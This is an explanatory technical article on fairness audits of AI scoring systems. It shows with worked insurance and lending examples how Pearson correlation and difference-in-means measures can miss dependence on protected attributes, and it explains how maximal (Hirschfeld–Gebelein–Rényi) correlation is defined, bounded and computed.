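# Maximal correlation and Pearson correlation in fairness audits of AI scores: how much dependence a linear audit misses

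## What a dependence audit asks and what Pearson correlation can see

A fairness audit of an AI system checks whether the system's output varies with personal characteristics it should not depend on. The output, or score, may be a price, a rank among job applications, a predicted risk, or a yes-or-no answer. The characteristic, usually age, sex or race, is called the protected attribute. Auditors often want one number that expresses how strongly the score depends on the attribute. The most familiar is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A Pearson correlation of zero does not, in general, mean that the score is independent of the attribute.

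Take a car insurer whose model quotes a yearly premium to each applicant, and an auditor who wants to know whether the premium depends on the applicant's age. Here are the quotes that two imaginary insurers give to the same five people:

| Age | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | $1,200 | $1,000 | $900 | $800 | $600 |
| Insurer B | $1,200 | $800 | $500 | $800 | $1,200 |

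Both insurers charge $900 on average, and at both, age completely determines the price. The audit only has to establish this dependence, not decide whether it is wrong. Some jurisdictions let insurers price by age, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025).

### What the auditor holds

The auditor's data is a table with one row per person, a column for the score and a column for the protected attribute. A third column, which many auditors lack, holds the true outcome, such as whether the driver later made a claim.

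The values in the attribute column are often estimates. US car and home insurers typically record age and gender but not race, so an auditor has to infer race, usually from names and addresses. *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* includes a trial of one popular method on 5.7 million North Carolina voter records. The method assigned the right group to 84% of voters overall but to only 62% of Black voters.

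Auditors may also have limited information about the scores. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares auditors who see only the final decisions with auditors who see scores, or the logits (log-odds) behind them. Auditors may not see the model itself at all. When Washington, DC's insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), planned an audit of car insurance prices, it wanted outcomes and decided not to ask for the structure, variables or weights of insurers' models, according to its *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*.

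### Two criteria

Write T for the score, S for the protected attribute and Y for the true outcome.

Demographic parity requires T to be statistically independent of S. The whole distribution of scores, not just the average, must be the same at every value of the attribute. The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that if a score satisfies this, so does every yes/no decision made by applying one common cutoff to it. For a yes/no decision, the criterion reduces to equal acceptance rates across groups. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, describes it in that form in an annex to its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025).

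Separation, also known as equalised odds, requires T to be independent of S among people with the same Y. For a yes/no decision, this means equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. It suits cases where the groups really differ in the outcome, since demographic parity would then prevent the scores from reflecting that difference.

The two criteria can point in opposite directions on the same data. In the DC audit, DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, drivers whom the regulator inferred to be Black paid 1.46 times the average premium of inferred white drivers. By demographic parity that is a gap at Black drivers' expense. But their average insured losses were 2.38 times as high. Actuaries who adapt separation to prices compare losses with premiums, because most drivers make no claim and sorting people by actual claims says little about their risk. On that comparison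 the gap runs the other way. (DISB found no evidence that Black drivers are riskier at the wheel, and it suggested studying the causes of the claims, road infrastructure among them.)

Statistically, though, both criteria require an auditor to determine from a table whether two columns are independent. Separation only adds the step of first grouping the rows by outcome.

### Pearson correlation on five customers

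The Pearson correlation of S and T is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Cov(S, T) / (σ_S σ_T)

The covariance is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives Pearson's r, which has no units and always lies between −1 and 1.

For the five customers above, the ages deviate from their mean of 50 by −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30. Insurer A's premiums deviate from $900 by 300, 100, 0, −100 and −300. The products are −9,000, −1,500, 0, −1,500 and −9,000, which sum to −21,000. The squared deviations sum to 2,250 for age and 200,000 for premium, and the square root of 2,250 × 200,000 is about 21,213. So r = −21,000 / 21,213, or about −0.99. (The division by five, which would turn the sums into averages, cancels.)

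Insurer B's premiums deviate from their $900 mean by 300, −100, −400, −100 and 300. Multiplying these by the corresponding age deviations gives −9,000, 1,500, 0, −1,500 and 9,000. The products sum to zero, so r = 0, even though a 20-year-old pays more than twice what a 50-year-old pays.

This is because r measures how well a straight line fits. Its square is the share of the variance in T that the best-fitting line in S explains. Insurer A's prices fall steadily with age, so a line fits them well, but Insurer B's prices fall and then rise again, and the best line through them is flat.

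Nor is this an accident of having five data points. Let S be uniform on [−1, 1], which one can picture as age rescaled so that the youngest applicant sits at −1 and the oldest at 1, and let the score be T = S². Then

Cov(S, T) = E[S³] − E[S] E[S²] = 0,

because E[S] and E[S³] both vanish: every positive value of S has an equally likely negative twin. The correlation is exactly zero in the whole population, so a bigger sample will not help. Yet S determines T. An employer who hired everyone with a score above 1/4 would take all the applicants with S beyond 1/2 in either direction and nobody in between.

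Independent variables always have zero correlation (provided the variances exist), so a correlation clearly different from zero is sound evidence against demographic parity. But an auditor cannot clear a system by finding zero correlation, because dependent variables can also be uncorrelated.

The correlation also depends on who applies. If the scoring rule stays at T = S² but only people with S between 0 and 1 apply, the correlation rises from 0 to √(15/16), about 0.97. Exact cancellation requires a symmetry that real data rarely has, so the realistic concern is partial cancellation, where r is small even though the dependence is large.

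Spearman's rank correlation, a common alternative, also fails to detect the dependence in this example. It replaces each value with its rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it is good at detecting any steady rise or fall, curved or straight. But here the rank of S² falls and then rises as S increases, just as S² itself does. In the population, the rank of S as a fraction is (S + 1)/2 and the rank of S² is |S|. Their covariance is half of E[S|S|], which is zero by the same symmetry.

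### Two groups and the difference in means

Many audits use the standardised mean difference d instead of correlation. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread within groups, which is equivalent to auditing with Pearson correlation.

Let a share p of people belong to one group and q = 1 − p to the other, and code S as 1 and 0. Let Δ be the difference between the group means and σ² the average of the two within-group variances, weighted by group share, so that d = Δ/σ. Then:

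- Cov(S, T) = pqΔ
- Var(S) = pq
- Var(T) = σ² + pqΔ²

Putting these into the definition of r and simplifying gives

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq)).

So r is zero exactly when d is. Otherwise, r also depends on the group shares. A difference of half a standard deviation gives r = 0.24 if the groups are equal in size, but only 0.15 if one group makes up a tenth of the population. An auditor who uses a fixed threshold for r would therefore tolerate larger gaps when they affect a small minority, probably without intending to.

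A difference in means can also miss dependence. Suppose an insurer charges everyone in one group $1,500, and in the other group charges half the people $1,000 and the other half $2,000. The averages are equal, so d and r are both zero, even though a person's price completely determines their group.

Actuarial guidance can overlook this. *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* proposes testing whether prices are independent by checking for "premium parity", or equal average premiums. In its worked example, two groups both pay $1,870 on average, and the paper concludes that the rates are "independent of the protected attribute (i.e., uncorrelated)". That conclusion is correct for the example, because there are only two price levels and each group splits evenly between them. But the paper also counts a rating structure as independent if its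 group differences offset one another in the average. The $1,500 example has this structure, and its prices are about as far from independent as prices can be.

When the score is a yes/no decision and there are two groups, Pearson correlation captures all the dependence between score and group, because equal average scores mean equal acceptance rates. This is the case in a small example from *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a framework for specifying fairness measures. One of its measures uses the Pearson correlation between a protected attribute and a risk score, with COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, as the motivating case. In the example, two of the three people in one group and one of the three in the other get the high-risk label, which gives a correlation of 1/3 in absolute value. If the score were on a ten-point risk scale instead, the correlation could miss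 some of the dependence.

### Where linear audits are in use

Linear measures entered machine learning partly because they are easy to optimise. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted to train classifiers whose acceptance rates were similar across groups. The ratio of acceptance rates is awkward to put into training: it is not convex, and it does not move at all until somebody crosses the decision boundary. So they constrained a proxy, the covariance between the protected attribute z and the signed distance d_θ(x) from a person's features x to the boundary:

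−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d_θ(x_i) ≤ c

Here N is the number of people in the training data, z̄ is the average of z, and a smaller c makes the constraint stricter. On real data, the constraint gave Zafar and colleagues fine control over the disparity, often with little loss of accuracy. But zero covariance doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates. If the distances are −1 and 1 in one group and −2, 1 and 1 in the other, both groups average zero and the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts half of the first group and two thirds of the second. Zafar and colleagues also wrote that equal acceptance rates would bring the covariance close to zero in a large sample, which isn't true in general. With distances of −1 and 1 in one group and −1 and 3 in the other, the classifier accepts half of each group, but the averages differ and the covariance isn't zero. In *Rényi Fair Inference*, Baharlouei,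 Beirami and colleagues (2019) objected to Pearson correlation because it can be zero even when variables are strongly dependent.

Linear measures remain in use outside research. In lending, *Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, a page by the fair-lending tool vendor FairPlay, presents the coefficient as a way to check whether a seemingly neutral variable is a proxy for race or gender. In insurance, New York's financial regulator issued a circular letter in July 2024 on insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data. A summary of the letter on JD Supra lists standardised mean differences among the metrics insurers may use, along with several that compare rates of favourable or adverse decisions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the regulator does not expect insurers to collect new personal data for these tests; they may use data they already have or can reasonably infer.

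The DC audit is the fullest public example. DISB obtained data on policies covering one driver and one vehicle, inferred each driver's race, and used linear regression to measure differences in average premium. Inferred white drivers paid an average of $705 a year and inferred Black drivers $1,031, a gap of $326. After the regression controlled for age, driving record, claim history and many other factors, $271 of the gap remained. DISB chose linear regression because it is widely used, relatively simple and understandable. It acknowledged that other techniques make fewer or different assumptions about the data, and it was open to adding some as a robustness check. The gap it found still shows dependence, since a difference in average premiums between races is one form of dependence. But if an insurer's average premiums were equal, this method could miss other ways in which premiums depended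 on race.

That audit is still going on. *Draft Private Passenger Auto Claims and Policy Data Call* (2026), a letter from the insurers' trade association NAMIC, describes a second phase covering the ten largest car insurers in the District. In January 2026 DISB also proposed a "balancing test", which would weigh how well a pricing factor predicts risk against how much of the racial premium gap it explains. The choice of measure has become part of the dispute. In June, NAMIC complained in *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026) that the proposal does not specify the functional form or the statistical model that define the gap. In *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026), the American Academy of Actuaries, the actuaries' professional body, preferred a qualitative weighing of predictive power against "correlation (i.e. disproportionate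 impact)" and named no coefficient.

These documents show that regulators and vendors use linear measures, but not how many audits use only those measures, or how often doing so hides dependence. A U-shaped price is easy to invent but could be rare among real scores. Maximal correlation, the largest Pearson correlation obtainable after transforming both the score and the attribute, gives a mathematical answer to how much dependence a linear audit can miss. Finding out how much such audits miss in practice requires data.

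## Maximal correlation and how to calculate it exactly

Insurer B's premiums have zero Pearson correlation with age when age is used unchanged. Replacing each age with its distance from 50 raises the correlation to 0.996, and replacing it with the premium Insurer B charges at that age raises it to exactly 1. Maximal correlation is the highest Pearson correlation an auditor could get by trying every such replacement for both the attribute and the score.

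To write that down, let f be a function that assigns a number to each value of the attribute S, and g a function that assigns a number to each value of the score T. Shifting a variable, or multiplying it by a positive constant, leaves its Pearson correlations alone. So f and g may as well have mean 0 and variance 1, and then their correlation is simply their average product. The maximal correlation is

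ρ(S, T) = sup E[f(S) g(T)],

where the supremum runs over all f and g with E[f(S)] = E[g(T)] = 0 and Var f(S) = Var g(T) = 1.

The functions don't have to be smooth or sensible. One candidate for f is a step at age 65, another is a U-shape, and if the attribute is race, f can give each group any number at all. Only constants are out, because they have no variance to standardise. When some pair reaches the supremum, its members are the optimal transformations. (The definition needs a supremum and not a maximum because for a few continuous distributions no pair quite gets there.)

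### Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi

The usual name, Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation, comes from three people who approached the quantity in different ways. Hirschfeld's *A Connection between Correlation and Contingency* (1935) starts with a finite table of probabilities. According to Lebart and Saporta's *Historical Elements of Correspondence Analysis and Multiple Correspondence Analysis* (2014), Hirschfeld asked whether one can always assign new numerical values to the rows and columns that make both regressions linear, so that the average of each variable is a straight-line function of the other. This is always possible, and a table with N rows and Q columns has up to min(N, Q) − 1 such solutions. At least one has a non-zero correlation unless the variables are independent. Hirschfeld saw that the idea extended to continuous distributions but thought applying it to them in practice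 was "nearly impossible".

Karl Pearson had come close in 1906, when he concluded that if some arrangement of the categories makes the regressions linear, any rearrangement lowers the correlation. De Leeuw, in *On the prehistory of Correspondence Analysis*, points out that this is false in general, and that Pearson lacked the theorem that such arrangements exist. A table can have several arrangements that make the regressions linear, and only the one with the highest correlation gives ρ.

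In 1941, Gebelein defined the coefficient through the maximisation, for both discrete and continuous distributions, and called it *Maximal-Korrelation*. He proved that it equals the absolute value of Pearson's r when two variables are jointly normal, so a linear audit misses no dependence in that case.

In *On Measures of Dependence*, Rényi (1959) listed seven postulates that a measure of dependence between any two random variables should satisfy, and checked the familiar measures against them. One of those measures, the correlation ratio, is the square root of the fraction of one variable's variance explained by its conditional mean given the other. Its value depends on which variable's variance is being explained, so Rényi tested the larger of the two values.

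| Postulate | Absolute Pearson correlation | Larger correlation ratio | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists for any two non-constant variables | no | no | yes |
| Same whichever variable comes first | yes | yes | yes |
| Lies between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Is 0 exactly when the variables are independent | no | no | yes |
| Is 1 whenever one variable determines the other | no | yes | yes |
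| Unchanged by one-to-one recoding | no | no | yes |
| Equals absolute Pearson correlation for normal variables | yes | yes | yes |

Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, states that of the measures Rényi considered, only maximal correlation satisfies all seven properties. Rényi had credited one other measure with all seven, Linfoot's coefficient √(1 − e^(−2I)), where I is the mutual information between the two variables. If the same fair coin toss is recorded twice, each record determines the other, so the coefficient should be 1. But their mutual information is ln 2, which makes Linfoot's coefficient √(3/4), about 0.87. The same problem can arise in an audit, because approve-or-decline decisions are also discrete.

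### Properties an auditor can use

ρ can't exceed 1 because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two variables with mean square 1 is at most 1. It also can't be negative, because reversing the sign of g turns any negative correlation into a positive one. ρ therefore has no direction. An auditor can't tell from a value of 0.3 which group fares worse, and has to look at the transformations or the scores themselves to find out.

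The standardised S and T are themselves among the candidate functions, so ρ is never below the absolute value of r. Rényi put the correlation ratios in between:

|r| ≤ either correlation ratio ≤ ρ.

Both r and the correlation ratios can be smaller than ρ. For points spread evenly over a disc, r and both correlation ratios are zero, because the average height is the same at every horizontal position. The variables are still dependent, since a point near the left or right edge can't be far up or down, and Rényi reports that Bártfai calculated ρ = 1/3 for this case. Zero correlation can also occur without a U-shape or a symmetric spread. In Rényi's own example, T = 5S³ − 3S with S uniform on (−1, 1), the curve rises, falls and rises again, giving r = 0 and ρ = 1.

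The property that matters most for demographic parity is that ρ = 0 only under independence. Rényi proved it with step functions. Let f be 1 for people younger than some age a and 0 for everyone else, and let g be 1 for scores below some cutoff b and 0 otherwise. If ρ is zero, these two functions are uncorrelated, which means that

P(S < a and T < b) = P(S < a) P(T < b).

This holds for every a and b, and that is what independence means.

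Recoding a variable one-to-one doesn't change its maximal correlation ρ with another variable, because every function of the recoded variable is also a function of the original, and vice versa. An auditor gets the same ρ from premiums in dollars or in logarithms. More usefully, ρ doesn't depend on which numbers stand for which racial groups. With three or more groups, Pearson correlation has no definite value until somebody chooses how to number them.

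Rounding a score, banding it or applying a cutoff cannot raise its maximal correlation with an attribute such as age. Any function of the processed score is also a function of the original score, so the supremum is taken over a subset of the same functions. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2015) notes that this follows from the definition. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives a version that also covers random processing, such as a lottery among tied applicants, as long as the lottery depends only on the score. If the maximal correlation between age and a credit score is 0.1, no approval rule that uses only the score can have a correlation above 0.1 with any grouping of ages. This bound no longer applies if a loan officer also uses other information about the applicant.

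Pearson correlation has no such guarantee. In the earlier insurance example, everyone in one group pays $1,500, while half of the other group pays $1,000 and half pays $2,000. If the groups are the same size, the Pearson correlation between group and premium is zero. Suppose the insurer flags every premium of $1,500 or more, which catches all of the first group and half of the second. Replacing the premium with this flag raises the absolute Pearson correlation with group from 0 to 0.58, while ρ falls from 1 to 0.58.

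### What a value of 1 means

As Rényi noted, ρ = 1 if f(S) = g(T) for some pair of non-constant functions f and g. This holds when the attribute determines the score or the score determines the attribute, but it can also hold when neither determines the other.

Maximal correlation can equal 1 even when neither variable fully determines the other. Suppose an insurer refuses to quote for anyone over 80 and sets everyone else's premium at random. Let f be 1 for people over 80 and 0 for the rest, and let g be 1 for "no quote" and 0 for any price. The two functions always agree, so ρ = 1, although premium is independent of age among people aged 80 or under. Rényi considered requiring that a measure equal 1 only when one variable fully determines the other. This seemed natural to him at first sight, but he rejected it as too restrictive.

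The same fact is a problem for raw samples. If no two people in the data share an age or a score, an auditor can always find functions that match perfectly, and the sample maximal correlation is almost always 1, as Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*. The calculations below assume the probabilities are known.

### The alternating calculation

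Searching over all functions sounds hopeless, but for a finite table it comes down to repeated averaging. Take a lender that sorts its applicants into three age bands of equal size and approves 30% of the youngest, 60% of the middle band and 30% of the oldest. As shares of all applicants:

| Age band | Approved | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 10.0% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Middle | 20.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
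| Oldest | 10.0% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| All | 40.0% | 60.0% | 100% |

With the bands coded 1, 2 and 3, the youngest and oldest cancel in the covariance, and r = 0.

The alternating procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with any standardised g. Here, code approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so after standardising, g is 1.225 for an approval and −0.816 for a refusal.
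2. Average g within each age band. This gives −0.204, 0.408 and −0.204.
3. Standardise the result. Its mean is already 0 and its standard deviation is 0.289, so f is −0.707, 1.414 and −0.707.
4. Swap roles. The average of f is 0.354 among approved applicants and −0.236 among declined ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, again 0.289, gives 1.225 and −0.816, which is the g from the start.

Nothing changes any more, so the procedure has converged, and the correlation between f and g is 0.289. The same number comes straight from the approval rates. They lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 away from the overall 0.4, so their variance is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02, and

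ρ = √(0.02/0.24) ≈ 0.289.

One round is enough here because a yes/no decision has only one standardised function, apart from its sign. With more than two outcomes, the procedure usually needs several rounds.

The optimal transformation f gives the youngest and oldest bands the same value and the middle band a different one, so the dependence that r missed is the difference in approval rate between the middle band and the other two. An auditor who recodes the bands as 0, 1 and 0 and computes the Pearson correlation with approval gets 0.289. The approval rate is a linear function of f, 0.4 + 0.141f, so the recoding also answers Hirschfeld's question for this table.

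Why averaging? Fix g and write h(S) for the conditional mean E[g(T) | S]. For any f,

E[f(S) g(T)] = E[f(S) h(S)],

because within each band f is constant and only the average of g counts. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right-hand side is largest when f is proportional to h, and its value is then the standard deviation of h. So each step picks the best possible partner for the function from the step before, and the correlation can never go down.

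This means that one only really has to search over one function. Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013) give this form, due to Rényi, in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*. Applied to functions of the score, it reads

ρ² = max Var(E[g(T) | S]), over all g with mean 0 and variance 1.

ρ² is the largest share of variance that the attribute explains in any function of the score. For the lender, age band explains 0.02/0.24, or about 8%, of the variance in decisions. *Rényi Fair Inference*, by Baharlouei and colleagues, proves that when one variable is binary, ρ² is also the proportional reduction in squared error from predicting that variable with a separate value for each category of the other. An auditor can therefore get ρ² from a standard linear regression of the decision on age, with an indicator for each band. If age enters as a single number,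 the regression gives r² instead.

The starting function matters a little. Suppose the auditor starts from the other side, with the band codes 1, 2 and 3, which a linear audit would also use. The average code is 2 among both approved and declined applicants, so the conditional mean is constant and the procedure stops because there is nothing to standardise. Kinjo and Ohkubo (2026), in *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, state that the starting function must have some correlation with the optimal transformation to avoid this. Random starting values almost always meet this condition.

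The method is older than the maximal correlation coefficient. According to Lebart and Saporta, Richardson and Kuder found it in 1933 while trying to improve how Procter and Gamble selected salesmen. Horst named it "reciprocal averaging" in 1935.

### The singular-value theorem

For a finite table there is also a direct route, which Witsenhausen published in 1975. Write P(i, j) for the probability that S takes its i-th value and T its j-th, with P(i) and P(j) for the row and column totals. Form the matrix

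Q(i, j) = P(i, j) / √(P(i) P(j)).

Then ρ is the second-largest singular value of Q. The largest singular value is the maximum of Σ u_i Q(i, j) v_j over vectors u and v of length 1. The second-largest is the maximum when u must also be perpendicular to the u that attained the first maximum, and v to the v that attained it.

To see why the theorem holds, put u_i = f(i)√P(i) and v_j = g(j)√P(j). The square roots cancel, and

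Σ u_i Q(i, j) v_j = Σ f(i) P(i, j) g(j) = E[f(S) g(T)].

The squared length of u is Σ f(i)² P(i), the mean square of f. So maximising over vectors of length 1 is the same as maximising the average product of f and g over functions with mean square 1. The only remaining requirement is that f and g have mean 0.

Without the mean-zero requirement, the best choice is f = g = 1, which gives an average product of 1, the maximum allowed by Cauchy–Schwarz. The largest singular value is therefore 1 for every table, dependent or not, and it belongs to the constant functions, whose vectors are √P(i) and √P(j). A function f has mean 0 exactly when Σ f(i) P(i) = 0, that is, when u is perpendicular to √P(i). The mean-zero requirement therefore removes only the constant pair, and the maximum becomes the second singular value.

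For the lender, Q is:

| Age band | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0.274 | 0.522 |
| Middle | 0.548 | 0.298 |
| Oldest | 0.274 | 0.522 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.289. The second left singular vector is (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408), and dividing each entry by √(1/3) gives the same f as the alternating calculation.

The results agree because averaging within rows and then within columns amounts to multiplying repeatedly by Q and its transpose, a standard way to find singular vectors. Kinjo and Ohkubo show that each update shrinks the error by the ratio of the third singular value to the second. Convergence is slow when those two values are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, there is more than one optimal pair, and the starting function determines which pair the method finds.

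The full set of singular values does more than produce ρ. Call them 1 = σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, with functions f_k and g_k to match. They rebuild the whole table:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + σ₂ f₂(i) g₂(j) + σ₃ f₃(i) g₃(j) + …].

For the youngest applicants and approval, this gives 1/3 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1, as it should. If σ₂ is zero, all the later terms are zero too, and the two variables in the table are independent. But two tables with the same σ₂ can differ in their later terms. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, use several of these terms when they train models to be fair, and they criticise Baharlouei and colleagues for using just one. Their generalised "HGR maximal correlation" is a sum over singular values, so it can exceed 1 and is comparable with ρ only when the sum has a single term.

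### The chi-square bound

Many auditors already compute a chi-square statistic, the usual test of whether two columns of categories are independent. It puts a ceiling on ρ. The squared entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values. For Q, that sum includes the 1 that every table has. Subtract it, and what is left is the chi-square divergence:

χ² = Σ (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j))² / (P(i) P(j)) = σ₂² + σ₃² + …

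χ² is a sum with no negative terms, and ρ² is its first term, so ρ² ≤ χ². If either variable has only two values, the sum has only one term and ρ² = χ², as Anantharam and colleagues note. This holds for the lender, where the squared entries of Q add up to 1.083, and subtracting 1 gives ρ² = 0.083. With 900 applicants who match the table exactly, the ordinary chi-square statistic would be 75, and 75/900 is also 0.083.

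With more categories, the chi-square bound is generally higher than the maximal correlation ρ. A table that Fisher analysed in 1940 classifies 5,387 Scottish schoolchildren by five hair colours and four eye colours. Lebart and Saporta report its three squared singular values after the trivial one as 0.1992, 0.0301 and 0.0009. So ρ is √0.1992, or 0.446, while the chi-square bound is the square root of the sum of all three values, √0.2302, or 0.480. Each full round of the alternating calculation would cut the error to about 15% of its previous size. The optimal transformations rank the colours from dark to light. The calculation uses no information about that order, so the method also suits unordered attributes such as race.

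χ² also gives a lower bound on ρ. The largest of three squares is at least their average, so here ρ² is at least 0.2302/3 and ρ is at least 0.277. In general, the lower bound on ρ² is χ² divided by one less than the smaller number of categories. An auditor who has only a published chi-square statistic and a sample size can therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the maximal correlation in the published table without seeing the table.

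The ceiling stops being informative when dependence is strong. Insurer B charges three different premiums, each to a separate set of ages, so the singular values are 1, 1 and 1. The divergence is 2, which gives a ceiling of √2, but maximal correlation cannot exceed 1.

For continuous variables the divergence can be infinite, but Rényi proved that optimal transformations exist whenever it is finite. He also gave an example where none exist, with points spread evenly between two curves that meet at the origin and share a tangent there. As t shrinks towards zero, the region narrows so fast that the statements "S is below t" and "T is below t" agree almost perfectly, and their correlation approaches 1. The maximal correlation ρ is therefore 1, but no pair of functions attains it. Optimal transformations can also exist without a finite divergence. If T = S and both are continuous, the divergence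 is undefined, but the standardised S and T attain ρ = 1.

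## How the possible gap depends on the type of score and attribute

Maximal correlation (ρ) is never smaller than the absolute value of Pearson's r, but how much larger it can be depends on the type of score and attribute. For a yes/no decision and two groups, ρ always equals |r|. For a price and an age, r can be 0 while ρ is 1. The correlation ratio lies between |r| and ρ and helps show where the difference comes from.

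### From r to ρ in two steps

Of the two correlation ratios, start with that of the score given the attribute. Write m(S) for the average score at each value of the attribute, and

η = (standard deviation of m(S)) / (standard deviation of T).

If age explains 9% of the variance in premiums, η is 0.3.

Now standardise S and T, so that r is simply E[ST]. Suppose an auditor may replace S with any standardised function f(S) but must leave the score alone. The argument behind the alternating calculation applies here with g(T) = T. The best f is proportional to m(S), and its correlation with the score is the standard deviation of m(S), which is η. Keeping S as it stood was one of the options, so |r| ≤ η. Next, let the auditor transform the score as well. Keeping the score as it stood was again one of the options, so

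|r| ≤ η ≤ ρ.

Csáki and Fischer (1960), in *On Bivariate Stochastic Connection*, give an identity that yields the exact size of the step from r to η. For standardised variables it reads

η² = r² + E[(m(S) − rS)²].

The line rS is the best straight-line fit to the averages m(S), so the last term is the mean squared distance between the averages and that line. Adding the step from η to ρ gives

ρ² = r² + E[(m(S) − rS)²] + (ρ² − η²).

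The middle term measures curvature, where the average score changes with the attribute but not along a straight line. The final term measures dependence that doesn't affect the average score, such as scores that are more spread out, or more often extreme, at some ages than at others. Insurer B's U-shaped premiums have r = 0 and η = ρ = 1, so all the missed dependence is curvature. In the example where one group pays $1,500 and the other pays $1,000 or $2,000, r and η are both 0 and ρ is 1, so all the missed dependence is in the final term.

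Some fairness researchers already use η², which equals the first-order Sobol' index that engineers use to measure how much each input affects a simulation's output. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) lists it as the measure that corresponds to demographic parity. An auditor who switches from r² to η² also captures any nonlinear relationship between the attribute and the average score. But η² is still zero whenever the average score is the same at every value of the attribute, even if the distribution of scores differs in other ways.

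Whether each term can be positive depends on how many values the variables take, since transforming a two-valued variable gains nothing.

| Attribute | Score | Curvature | Dependence beyond the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Yes/no | None | None |
| Two groups | Many values | None | Possible |
| Several groups, or age | Yes/no | Possible | None |
| Several groups, or age | Many values | Possible | Possible |

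### Two groups and a yes/no decision

If the two groups are coded S = 0 and S = 1, any function f that equals a in the first group and b in the second can be written as f(S) = a + (b − a)S, which is linear in S. Any function of a binary decision is linear in the decision for the same reason. The maximal correlation ρ therefore equals |r|, the absolute Pearson correlation, and a linear audit of the decision misses no dependence.

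This also works for separation if the auditor reports a separate r for each true outcome. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a positive correlation among people who repaid their loans could cancel a negative one among people who defaulted.

The result applies to the decision, not to the score behind it. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts one person from each group, so r between decision and group is zero. A cutoff of 0.6 accepts one person from the second group and nobody from the first.

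A complete measure can also be low when the disparity is extreme. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants, and a lender approves half of all applicants but nobody from the minority. Then |r| and ρ are both only 0.33, the highest value possible with these group sizes and this approval rate.

### Two groups and a many-valued score

Consider two groups of equal size with these scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
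|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Both groups have an average score of 2, so r = 0. The correlation ratio of the score given the group is also zero. It equals |r| whenever there are only two groups, because a straight line can always pass through both group averages.

When the attribute has two values, the maximal correlation ρ equals the correlation ratio of the group given the score, which measures how well the score predicts the group. Recoding a two-valued attribute doesn't change the strength of its correlation with any function of the score, so ρ is simply the highest correlation between the group and a function of the score, which is the correlation ratio.

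To calculate it, take the share of people at each score who belong to group B. At scores 1 and 3 the share is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4) = 2/3, and at score 2 it is 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1/4. The overall share is 1/2. Since 60% of people score 1 or 3 and 40% score 2, the variance of the share is

0.6 × (1/6)² + 0.4 × (1/4)² = 1/24.

Group membership, coded 0 and 1, has variance 1/4. So ρ² = (1/24)/(1/4) = 1/6, and ρ is about 0.408.

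The result can be checked with the chi-square divergence, which *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) uses as a training penalty. It equals the sum of the squared entries of Q minus 1, which here is again 7/6 − 1 = 1/6.

Here r misses a difference in spread. The variance of the scores is 0.8 in group B and 0.4 in group A. An employer who selects only people with a score of 3 takes 20% of A and 40% of B, while one who selects everyone with a score of 2 or more takes 80% of A and 60% of B. The difference in means is the sum of these selection-rate gaps over all the cutoffs. It is zero because group B is 20 percentage points ahead at one cutoff and 20 behind at the other.

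Han and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the difference in means is never larger than the average size of the selection-rate gap over all cutoffs. They propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions instead, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In their experiments on US census data, a network trained with a penalty on the difference in means gave men and women nearly equal average scores but differently shaped distributions. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls equal averages "weak" demographic parity and equal distributions "strong" demographic parity.

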